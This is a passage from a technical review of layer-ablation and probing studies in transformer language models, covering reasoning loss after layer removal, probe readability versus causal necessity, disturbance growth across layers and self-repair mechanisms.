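Losing the second-to-last layer hurt Qwen3-8B less than losing a middle one did, but it hurt s1.1-7B more. The AIME24 scores are coarse because each problem is worth 3.3 points, but the larger MATH500 test shows the same pattern. All the scores are somewhat inflated because the team chose the best of five learning rates for each test using that same test. Still, the results don't support a general rule that long reasoning needs late layers more than middle ones.

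In the arithmetic experiments, the seven layers that Shrestha and colleagues removed from s1.1-7B based on Block Influence were probably middle layers too, because s1.1-7B was trained from Qwen 2.5 7B.

Before fine-tuning, both kinds of removal increased repetition. Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. In s1.1-7B, the share of looping responses rose from 30% to 83% when layer 16 was removed and to 97% when layer 26 was removed. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 10% to 40% without layer 20 and to 53% without layer 34. The symptom battery's 80-token limit makes such loops harder to observe, because a model may write several hundred tokens of sensible text before it starts looping.

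Changing the decoding rule did not solve the problem. With one layer removed from Qwen3-8B, a strong penalty on repeated tokens lowered AIME24 accuracy from 48% to 12%. This drop is not surprising, because a mathematical derivation has to repeat its symbols.

### Whether more training restores the loss

Fine-tuning on a modest amount of data helps only partly. Wang and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions. The verbatim loops almost disappeared, but the models still repeated the same steps in different words, and they fell further behind the intact model as the token limit rose.

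Shrestha and colleagues tried a more favourable arrangement. They removed a quarter of the layers, then trained each model on about 54,000 GSM8K solutions written by its own intact version. These are its GSM8K scores:

| Model | Intact | After removal | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

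Only 43% of Mistral's training solutions were correct, which may partly explain its poor recovery. The other two models had much better training solutions. Reinforcement learning and ten times as much general training data also left Qwen well below its original score.

In Llama, Block Influence selects a block of layers at roughly 70% to 95% of depth, and removing eight such layers reduced GSM8K accuracy almost to zero. In a separate comparison, the team fine-tuned one version of Llama without eight layers chosen by Block Influence and another without its last eight. Both kept about 90% of their original multiple-choice performance. On summarisation, the first kept 75% of its original score and the second only 3%. Removing the last two layers left 4% of the summarisation score but 87% of the GSM8K score, so the end of the network can matter much more for one kind of writing than for another.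 Qwen without its last two layers kept over 90% of both scores.

Much heavier retraining can work better. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a reasoning model that combines attention with state-space layers. NVIDIA cut it from 62 layers to 56 and made it narrower, reducing it from 12 to 9 billion parameters. The company then trained the smaller model to match the larger one's predictions on more than 130 billion tokens, around 400 times as many as Gromov's team used for healing. It also added several rounds of reinforcement learning and preference training. The smaller model performed about as well as the original on most benchmarks.

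Even there, scores fell as more layers were removed. In an early comparison after 6 billion tokens of retraining, versions with 56, 54 and 52 layers averaged 51.5%, 47.4% and 44.9% on reasoning tests. A larger cut was harder to repair. Shrestha and colleagues examined a Llama model that had lost half its layers and then been retrained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the score of the model it came from. The released version had not gone through NVIDIA's later stages of training, so the comparison with Nemotron is uneven.

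### Abilities that short prompts leave untested

The evidence on multi-step reasoning is now substantial, at least for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. There is less evidence on three other abilities that are hard to test with a short prompt.

The closest evidence above on long contexts is Song and colleagues' key lookup task. Llama 3.1 8B remained nearly perfect when they removed any single layer beyond the first few, so no single late layer seems necessary for finding an item in the prompt. But they scored the task by likelihood, the method least sensitive to late damage. The task also doesn't test whether a model can write a long answer that stays consistent with a long document, which is harder.

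TriviaQA and NQ-Open results measure factual recall but do not separate common facts from rare ones. A small shift in the logits may be more likely to change the answer to an obscure question, because the model probably gives the right answer a smaller lead over the alternatives. Sorting the questions by how often each fact appears in the training data would test this. Song and colleagues also found that supplying relevant evidence with a question made Llama more robust, especially to the removal of middle and late layers, perhaps because those layers help to recover facts the prompt does not contain.

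A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. The experiments in this section measure accuracy, which can stay the same while calibration gets worse. The earlier perplexity results show that damage to the last layer can change probabilities considerably, but not whether it makes the model overconfident or too cautious. Finding out requires comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy after lesions at each depth.

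Most models can lose any one late layer except the last and still write short, fluent text and rank a few given answers almost as well as before. This does not extend to removing several late layers together, or to long reasoning, where losing a single layer at 85% of depth can be enough to make a fluent model fail at arithmetic.

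## Information that is present but not needed

In most of the lesion experiments, damage to early layers did the most harm, and losing a single late layer seldom spoiled short, fluent text. Decoding studies, which test what a simple classifier can read from a layer's activations, tend to find linguistic information in the middle and late layers instead. The results differ partly because the two methods examine different parts of the computation.

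The classifier in a decoding study, called a probe, usually reads the residual stream, which by layer l contains the token's embedding and every earlier layer's update:

x_l = x_0 + F_0 + F_1 + … + F_{l−1}

Deleting layer 20 directly removes only that layer's update, F_20, but a probe placed after layer 20 also reads the updates from all earlier layers. If layer 3 adds the information that a noun is plural, and no later layer erases it, the probe can read it even though layer 20 did not help compute it.

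### Readable or necessary

A probe can decode information from a layer even though nothing later in the model uses it. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found an apparent case in a four-layer Mamba model, which uses state-space layers instead of attention. The model had learned to report whether the number of ones so far in a string of digits was odd or even (the parity). In one training run, Jiang removed 23 directions from the activations of the last layer. A new probe then identified the parity correctly only 51.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but the model's accuracy did not fall. The model may still have used the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

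A layer can also be necessary for computing a feature that no probe can read there. In Jiang's Mamba models, parity was hard to read in the early layers but easy to read in the last, which could not have computed it without the digits the early layers passed on. Deleting the first layer of a transformer also usually destroys the model's abilities, even those that depend on features no probe can find until much later layers.

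Both patterns can occur at a single layer. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) split the feed-forward computation of Gemma-2-2B into many small features. They traced which features raised a probe's score for a concept and which led to the model's next token, then removed each group.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
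|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The team's choice of groups partly guarantees this result, since the first group excludes every feature that the tracing linked to the next token. Removing the shared features changed many tokens, so the model uses some of what the probe reads. The test also covers only one token, and information about toxicity might matter for a later one.

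Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar but less extreme split at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They ranked features by how closely they matched a truth probe and separately by how strongly they affected the model's true-or-false answers. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings. Removing shared features reversed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features.

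### A language pipeline in BERT

The best-known decoding map comes from BERT, an early transformer that processes a whole text at once and was trained to fill in missing words. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) proposed that BERT's layers follow the order of older language-processing software, which first labelled parts of speech, then analysed grammar and finally dealt with meaning. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes for eight labelling tasks. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

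They trained a series of probes for each task, giving each one access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_l is the improvement in score when layer l becomes available, the expected layer for a task is

E = Σ_l l·Δ_l / Σ_l Δ_l

In the 24-layer version of BERT, the order of the tasks across the layers matched the traditional language-processing pipeline: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information tended to lie in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across almost the whole network.

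The expected layer is an average, so it may be a layer that produced no gain. Gains of 10 points at layer 2 and 5 points at layer 8 give an expected layer of 4. Tenney and colleagues also measured the weight a probe learned to put on each layer when it had access to all of them. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1–7, roughly the first quarter of the model, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9–20. The team attributes the early gains to easy examples that a probe can label from shallow cues.

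The order also holds only on average. In a sentence saying that a player "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying Toronto as the one being smoked. So information about meaning sometimes determines a lower-level label.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the main results but disputed their interpretation in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They argued that a task may seem to belong to a late layer because its examples span more words. In the 12-layer version of BERT, grammatical links had a lower expected layer than named entities at every span length they compared. But if all the grammatical links spanned at least nine words and all the names three to five, the order reversed. By varying the mixture of lengths for seven tasks,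 they could produce 196 different orders. That is a small share of the 5,040 possible orders, so length does not fully determine the order, but it is enough to undermine the idea of a simple pipeline.

The exact depths also differ across other studies of BERT. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of the early research, reports wide agreement that syntax is most prominent in the middle layers. In one study it covers, probes recovered sentence structure best from layers 6–9 of the 12-layer model and layers 14–19 of the 24-layer one. In another, parts of speech were also easiest to read in the middle layers, not near the start. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) describes a pipeline-like order in Dutch and multilingual versions, but useful information was spread over many layers, and the most informative layers were usually early in the second half of the model.

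Roll's team found a loosely similar order with their symptom battery. Syntactic symptoms peaked at the very start, and several semantic ones peaked in the first half. The results differ more on how deep in the model these functions lie. Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

### Word meanings and strange sentences

Decoding studies of newer models often find semantic information around the middle of the network or later. Lad and colleagues trained probes to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Across several families of models, the probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At the peak, the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions of the next token. They conclude that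 the model has built features of meaning by this point but has not yet turned them into a prediction.

The model may still have the meaning after the probe's accuracy falls, because the probe reads only the vector at the word itself and attention may have copied the information elsewhere. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 to answer logic questions. From layer 7 onward, they could zero almost every token's vector except those of the full stops and question marks, and the model's accuracy stayed high. A probe on the other words would have missed whatever had moved to the punctuation. The same test gave very different results in a DeepSeek and a Gemma model, so the GPT-2 result is not a general rule about where models store information.

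*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) looks for the layer at which a model detects that a sentence makes no sense. The study gave the 32-layer model Phi-2 1,520 sentences, half of which ended strangely, such as "The baker near the school bakes sunlight." A probe at each layer scored the sentences, and its AUC is the chance that it scores a random strange sentence above a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was reliably above chance only in layers 18–30, about 55% to 94% of depth, and peaked at 0.723 in layer 22 (68%).

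The failure to find anything in the early layers is weak evidence, although it seems to conflict with the early semantic symptoms in the lesion map. The probe used one number per layer, the average of all activations across all tokens. In Phi-2, a token's vector cannot depend on later words, so the normal and strange versions of a sentence have identical vectors before the last word. Averaging over the whole sentence dilutes the only part that differs. A probe on the full vector of the last word could find the anomaly in much earlier layers.

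On another measure in the same study, the strange sentences occupied slightly more dimensions of the activation space than the normal ones in layers 1–6, with the largest difference, 1.9, at layer 5. The early layers may be detecting nonsense, but this difference does not show that they are, because the nouns in the strange endings may have been more varied.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence on grammar. For each of 67 grammatical contrasts, it identified the 1% of residual-stream entries that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Zeroing these entries in seven models lowered accuracy on new minimal pairs by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random entries. Information that was easy to read was therefore often needed too, although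 the loss ranged from 20.9 points in a Gemma model to 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. These averages combine all layers, so they do not show at what depth the grammatical information matters most.

### Predicting brain activity

Researchers also compare models with the human brain. They record brain activity while people read or listen, run the same text through a model, and fit a regression that predicts the recordings from one layer's activations. The layer with the best predictions is the most aligned with the brain. Roll and colleagues write that such studies commonly find the best alignment in middle to late layers, citing Caucheteux and King's *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022).

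The regression works much like a probe, except that it predicts a brain recording instead of a grammatical label. It can show that a layer contains information related to brain activity, but not that the model needs that information, or that this layer computed it.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou make a looser comparison with the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a person reads or hears a word that does not fit its context. They suggest that models and people both detect such anomalies only after taking in enough of the sentence. But they recorded no brain activity, and a model's layer does not correspond to a fixed number of milliseconds.

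Roll and colleagues argue that their lesion map differs from the brain-alignment results because lesions mainly measure causal necessity, while brain alignment measures information content. On this account, a late layer could predict brain activity very well even if the model can do without it.

### Testing the explanation

Jiang's bracket experiments support the idea that readability and vulnerability can peak at different depths in the same model. Jiang fine-tuned two Pythia transformers and a Mamba model, all pretrained on text, to report how deeply nested each point in a string of brackets is. At each layer, Jiang fitted a probe and then removed the direction it used from the activations.

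| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Most harmful layer for removal | Accuracy lost there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 (98.8% correct) | 7 | 30 points |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 (98.8%) | 9 | 21 points |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 (99.0%) | 19 | 46 points |

In all three models, removal did the most harm at an earlier layer than the one where the probe did best. The losses varied between training runs, with standard deviations of about 20 points. In Pythia-160M, the nesting depth was readable within the first few layers, so the probe did only slightly better at its best layer than at many others.

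However, removing one direction does not show whether the model needs the information. When Jiang trained a new probe after the removal, it usually recovered the original accuracy, because the activations also held the information in other directions. Suppose a vector contains two copies of a value, (y, y), and the probe uses the first. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read the second. The model will fail if its later layers rely on the first copy but will be unaffected if they rely on the second, even though it needs y in both cases.

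To remove the information more fully, Jiang deleted one probe direction after another, training a new probe each time. In the last layer of a four-layer transformer trained on parity, this reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 95%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by 0.1%. On the same task, the pretrained Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random directions, even though the removal was usually incomplete. So information that seemed unused when Jiang removed one direction was usually necessary.

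This complicates the explanation from Roll's team. The information in late layers may still be necessary, even though necessity and information content are different. The model computes its output from the final residual stream, so that stream must still contain, in some form, whatever the model needs to predict the next token. A late layer may be dispensable because earlier layers have already supplied that information and its own update adds little. In that case, "present but not needed" would describe the layer's update more accurately than the information in the stream.

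Neither kind of map is reliable by itself. A probe may succeed by using shallow cues, or fail because it is too simple or is applied to the wrong token. A lesion may seem harmless because another component compensates or because the test is too easy. For example, a model without layer 23 wrote fluently but got its arithmetic wrong, so a test of fluency alone would have missed the damage. The brain-alignment studies and the lesion study also used different models and tasks, which could explain part of the gap between their results.

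### Readable information in an unusable form

Roll and colleagues also tested whether their lesions erase information that a probe can read. Lesions to the feed-forward part and to the key matrix each changed the results of linear probes by less than 2%. The similarity between the intact and damaged activations was 0.933 after feed-forward lesions and 0.976 after key lesions, where 1 means they match apart from rotation and overall scale. The activations therefore changed mostly in ways that did not affect what the probes could read.

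In another part of the study, damage to a single gate matrix reduced grammatical accuracy to about the level of guessing. That result and the probe result may come from different lesions, because the paper does not specify which model and layers the probe test used. Together, they therefore do not establish that a lesion can wreck a model's output and leave its linguistic information intact. Roll and colleagues describe the probes as coarse and claim only that the lesions did not erase the features these probes could detect.

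A lesion could plausibly leave information that a retrained probe can read but the model's later layers cannot use, because researchers can retrain the probe after the lesion, while the later layers keep the weights they learned from intact activations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the main directions that distinguish one language from another. In three models, the original probe's accuracy in identifying the language fell to between 24% and 36% at the layers chosen for the test. Retrained probes stayed above 99.7% in every setting. If later layers behave like the original probe, they may also be unable to use the information that remains.

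To test this directly, researchers could lesion each layer of one model in turn, record the damage to its writing, and check how well both the original and retrained probes work on the altered stream. They could do the same with the regression that predicts brain activity. If deleting a late layer barely changed the predictions from the layers after it, earlier layers must have supplied most of the information behind the late peak in brain alignment. If the predictions became much worse but the writing did not, the late layer would be adding information that helps predict brain activity but that the model does not need for writing.

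## Why early damage spreads through the rest of the model

A lesion near the input usually harms a model more than the same lesion near the output. This may be partly because later layers magnify the disturbance or depend on something that only the first layers supply. A few early parts may also have an outsized effect on everything after them. Self-repair works against these effects, but it seems to help much less after early damage than after damage in the middle of the network.

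### How a disturbance travels

Let d_k be the difference between the damaged and the intact residual stream at the entrance to layer k. If a lesion removes layer l completely, the disturbance starts as the missing update, d_{l+1} = −F_l. In each later layer, the residual connection carries the disturbance forward unchanged, and the layer's own output also shifts because its input has shifted. For a small disturbance, that shift is J_k d_k, where the matrix J_k (the Jacobian) records how strongly each output of the layer responds to each input. The sum is

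d_{k+1} = (I + J_k) d_k

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, derive the same expression. The disturbance passes through one such matrix per layer, so even small changes in its length compound.

Four of the five models that Roll and colleagues lesioned have 16 layers. In such a model, 15 layers follow the first one, and four follow the layer at 73% of depth. If every layer changed the disturbance's length by the same percentage, this would be left at the output:

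| Change per layer | After 15 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.2 times the original | 1.5 times |
| 10% shrinkage | 21% of the original | 66% |

If disturbances grow as they pass through the layers, early damage reaches the output larger than late damage; if they shrink, it arrives smaller, and late damage should do more harm. The number of remaining layers therefore can't explain the difference until someone measures whether disturbances grow or shrink.

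### Growth in early layers, shrinkage later

In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the output of Llama 2 7B's layers, one layer at a time. The noise vector was 1% as long as the stream vector, and the researchers tracked its relative size through the remaining layers. Noise added in early layers grew, while noise added in middle and late layers shrank and the stream's direction turned back towards its undisturbed path. Other models had the same overall pattern, although layers only a few positions apart could differ greatly. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) also reports that streams displaced at three middle layers moved back towards their usual course.

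Jaca's team disturbed the input vector of a single token in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about level through the middle layers, and shrank in the last ones. The same happened in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

Early layers seem to magnify a disturbance and later layers to shrink it, so which layers it passes through matters more than how many. Suppose the first four layers after an early lesion each magnify the disturbance by 50% and the next 11 each shrink it by 5%. The disturbance then reaches the output at 2.9 times its original length. One that passes through only the last four layers reaches the output at 81% of its original length.

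Normalisation may help explain the early growth. It removes the part of a disturbance that points along the residual stream and divides the rest by the stream's length. That length increases with depth, so a disturbance of a given size changes the input to an early layer more than the input to a late one.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) shows that how much a disturbance grows also depends on its kind. Changes to the stream's direction grew by a factor of 24.8 by the final layer, while changes to its length that started at the same size grew by a factor of 7.8. These figures are based on absolute distances, whereas Jing's team measured the disturbance relative to the stream. Because the stream itself gets longer, a disturbance can grow in absolute terms and still become a smaller part of the stream.

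### The size of the disturbance

When Jing and colleagues reduced the noise to 0.01% of the stream's length, it grew from every layer they tested, including those that had absorbed the larger noise. They suggest that tiny disturbances follow the linear formula, while larger ones engage the network's nonlinear parts, such as normalisation and the softmax in attention, which push the stream back towards its usual states.

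Rounding error may also contribute. Jing and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers differ by about 0.05% to 0.1%, more than the noise itself. They argue that the smooth transition between the two behaviours rules out numerical artefacts. But Jaca's team, which also used 16-bit numbers, found that when the initial disturbance was small enough, its size no longer affected the measured disturbance, because rounding set a minimum. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that microscopic disturbances grew to similar sizes almost regardless of their direction, and links this to finite precision.

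Most lesions are far larger than either kind of noise. If a layer's input and output have a cosine similarity of 0.95, deleting the layer creates a disturbance at least 31% as long as the stream. The measurements at 1% are the better guide of the two, but they describe mild damage, and the formula is only roughly accurate for a deleted layer.

### Differences between models and directions

Garcia estimated the norm of J_k, the largest factor by which a layer's own response can stretch a small disturbance, in two models with 24 layers each:

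| Layer | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| 23, the last | 2.2 | 12.3 |

The first layer is highly sensitive in both models, but the late layers differ greatly. This fits the finding by Lad's team that swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia but not in GPT-2. The norms leave out the residual connection, so a value below 1 does not prove that a disturbance shrinks. With the connection included, a norm of 0.75 means a disturbance could end up anywhere from 25% to 175% of its original length.

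A single growth rate also hides large differences between directions. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) calculates the full matrices I + J_k for Llama 3.1 8B and two other models, and multiplies them from the first layer to the last. In Llama, the product has an effective rank of 6.7, so about seven of the 4,096 directions account for most of what a small early disturbance does to the final stream. The last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436. Models learn the first-to-last bottleneck during training, which reduced the product's effective rank in OLMo 3 7B from about 326 to 42.

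A random disturbance has only about 4% of its length in any given seven of 4,096 directions. An early lesion could therefore be nearly harmless or disastrous, depending on how much it disturbs those seven directions. This may partly explain why some early layers are indispensable while their neighbours are not.

Spelling mistakes, which disturb a model before its first layer, also affect different models in different ways. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) describes two patterns across five models. In some, the difference from a run on clean text jumped early and faded by the middle of the network. In others, it grew towards the output, especially in the larger models of a family. Small trained adapters added to early layers to correct the errors did more harm than good, because they also disturbed every later layer on clean text.

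### Spreading from token to token

Attention also carries a disturbance from one token to others. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted some of the numbers in an arithmetic sequence and gave the sequence to a 10-layer attention-only model. They then replaced the activations at selected positions with those from the clean sequence. At layer 0, replacements at the corrupted positions changed the correct answer's score about 20 times as much as replacements elsewhere. By layers 3–4, replacements at the other positions had the larger effect, so repairing only the corrupted positions was no longer enough. Pretrained language models showed a similar shift, at a depth that varied with the task.

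Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that Llama 3.1 8B could answer a question about a disturbance to its activations if the disturbance came in an early layer. They added a vector to the activations of one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence they had altered. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time when they added the vector at layer 2, but no better than chance beyond layer 8. Vectors added later had fewer layers to affect the answer. They were also weaker relative to the residual stream, because their length was fixed while the stream grows with depth.

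### Dividing the same damage differently

Jing and colleagues also tested whether growth predicts real damage. They removed 70% of Llama 2 7B's weights and varied only how they divided the removals among layers. Within each layer, they used a standard method called Wanda to choose which weights to remove.

| How the removals were divided | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No removals | 5.1 |
| Equally | 72.9 |
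| Fewest in the first layer, rising in equal steps | 22.0 |
| By each layer's share of unusually large activations | 30.6 |
| The same, with fewer removals in layers whose noise grew | 23.2 |
| The same, with random adjustments instead | 36.7 |

Sparing the early layers cut perplexity by more than two-thirds without changing the total number of weights removed. The measured growth was also informative, since adjusting for it helped and random adjustments did not. The team tuned the strength of both adjustments on the same text collection it used for scoring, so the absolute gains may be somewhat inflated. In a few other models, the adjustment made no difference or made results slightly worse.

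A lesion removes some or all of a layer's contribution, and later layers may depend on what is missing, so noise growth alone cannot explain the effects of early damage.

### Turning word fragments into words

Tokenizers often split uncommon words into fragments. Lad and colleagues propose that early layers combine the fragments into vectors that represent whole words or entities, such as a person's full name. They call this detokenization. If later layers operate on words and entities, they cannot work properly when they receive fragments.

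Their evidence comes from attention. In early layers, tokens attend mostly to the few tokens just before them, and attention becomes less local with depth. They also compared 16-token sequences whose last four tokens formed a single word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences whose last four did not. In the single-word sequences, one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moved information from the word's earlier fragments to its last one. Heads that do this are called subjoiner heads. The last fragment attended most strongly to the first, which did not happen in the comparison sequences.

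These patterns show that the first layers gather the right information, but not that later layers need it. A more direct test would be to disable the subjoiner heads and check whether the model gets worse at words split into several tokens but not at single-token words.

Attention in the first layer can read the embeddings of earlier tokens, so the layer's output depends on them. Lad and colleagues write that the first layer depends only on the current token, but their definition of a layer includes attention. Their claim is true of the embedding that enters the layer and of the first feed-forward part in Pythia, which runs in parallel with attention and receives only the current token's vector. In GPT-2, the feed-forward part runs after attention, so it also depends on earlier tokens.

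The first layer may well act as an extension of the embedding, as Lad's team suggests, but it also begins to combine tokens. This distinction matters because the first layer's attention is one of the few cornerstone parts that Zhang and colleagues identified.

Swapping the first two layers has a catastrophic effect, which supports the idea that later layers depend on earlier ones. Both layers still run, but layer 1 apparently cannot use raw embeddings, and running layer 0 afterwards does not undo the damage.

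### Single parts with an outsized effect

Early damage could also be severe because a few neurons or weights affect every later layer. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* notes that models can lose many attention heads with little harm, but cites experiments by Qin and colleagues in which removing a few critical neurons made a model write repetitive noise. Those experiments alone do not show that such neurons are in early layers.

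Massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that are far larger than the rest, suggest how one small part could have so much influence. Normalisation divides the whole stream by its root-mean-square size, so one huge entry can set the scale for all the others. For example, a stream with 4,095 entries of size 1 and one of size 500 has a root-mean-square size of about 7.9. If a lesion removes the large entry, the root-mean-square size falls to about 1, and every other entry becomes nearly eight times larger after normalisation.

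The residual connection carries such an entry forward until another layer changes it. If a single weight in an early layer produces the entry, losing that weight could change the input to almost every later layer.

The harm might be mostly spoofing, caused by the change in scale rather than lost information. Replacing the large entry with its average value would test this. If the model then worked normally, that would show it needs the entry's size but no information specific to the text.

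### How models compensate for damage

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to clearly demonstrate self-repair after damage to whole attention layers, though Wang and colleagues had described "backup heads" in GPT-2 small in 2022. McGrath's team tested a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one part of a layer at a time with that part's output on an unrelated prompt, and compared two measures. The direct effect is how much a part's output raises the score of the model's chosen token when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when later layers can respond.

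If a component has a direct effect of 0.5, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3, or 60% of the loss. McGrath's team found that this compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss. Some of it came from later attention layers that began to contribute more. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the leading token and did so less after the damage.

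The model had no dropout during training, so dropout, which may have made GPT-2 more robust, is not necessary for this kind of compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text. Self-repair appeared in several model families, mostly for heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss. In other cases, later components did worse after the damage, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

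They attribute possibly 30% of the repair to normalisation. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which raises the remaining scores. If the correct token has a score of 15, a 2% increase adds 0.3, as much as the repair in the example above.

Some apparent repair may be a side effect of how later heads normally work, rather than a response to damage. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 small after the removal of three heads that copy a name to the output. Two later heads that normally counteract this copying account for 39% of the self-repair, because they subtract less when there is less copying to counteract.

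Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is the general rule. If one neuron adds 3 to the correct answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1, the net contribution is 2. Removing the first neuron also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3, and it looks as if the model has repaired a third of the damage.

They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the answer. The team weakened that signal in steps and measured how later neurons and other directions in the weights responded. If these were backups that switched on after damage, their contribution should have stayed constant and then jumped. Instead, it followed the formula

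E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 when intact to −1 when fully reversed. "Own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is fixed and negative for a component that opposes the signal. Of the 81 directions the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these opposed it. The team chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so that proportion may not hold elsewhere. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response here, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

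### Why repair fails after early damage

In McGrath's experiments, disabling early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Early layers do little to promote any particular next token themselves. Later layers compute the prediction from what the early layers produce, so a backup that promotes the same token would have to work from the same damaged input.

The mechanisms behind late repair are also poorly suited to early damage. A smaller divisor in the final normalisation helps only if the remaining scores still favour the right token. Without their first layer, the models in Lad's study spread their probability over many tokens, leaving little for normalisation to strengthen. Reduced opposition doesn't help much either, because it can't supply a signal that the model never computed.

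Models can recover from some very early damage, such as corrupted input. Garg and Beck found that language models often still answered correctly when some words in a prompt were missing, misspelled or replaced, though accuracy fell as the corruption increased. In those cases, the other words and all the layers were intact. A lesion in the first layer affects the processing of every token, so the model has no undamaged context to draw on. Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted input and recovery from a lesion as related but distinct problems.

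Even when the input is corrupted, the state after the first layer partly determines whether the model will recover. A simple classifier given only that state predicted failure with an average AUC of 0.78.

Early repair may be more common than these studies suggest. Ahmad and colleagues point out that researchers usually look for it by measuring direct effects on the output scores, which becomes less reliable further from the output. They believe this is why all the compensating components found so far lie in late layers. Their own experiments do not settle this, because the neurons they disturbed were all between 58% and 89% of the way through their models. But the total damage already reflects any undetected repair, and it is still severe when a model loses its first layer.

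## Why late layers change the residual stream so little

Most late layers turn the residual stream by only a small angle, which is why pruning methods that remove the layers with the smallest changes tend to select them. The most developed explanation is that in pre-norm models, no layer rescales the residual stream, so as the stream grows, an update of a given size changes it less.

### How a growing stream dilutes updates

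Pre-norm gives every layer an input of standard size, so before training, layers at all depths produce updates of about the same size. Suppose that every entry of the embedding has a variance of 1, and that each layer adds an independent update whose entries also have a variance of 1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the stream entering layer l (counting from 1) has a variance of

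1 + (l − 1) = l

The stream's size therefore grows as √l, and layer l's update is 1/√l times as large as the stream it joins. Independent vectors with thousands of entries are almost at right angles to each other, so the angular distance that each update produces follows too:

| Layer | Update as a share of the stream | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.15 |
| 16 | 25% | 0.08 |
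| 64 | 12.5% | 0.04 |

Training could cancel the dilution by giving later layers larger weights. But Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that most developers train with weight decay, which discourages this by pulling weights towards zero. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same argument.

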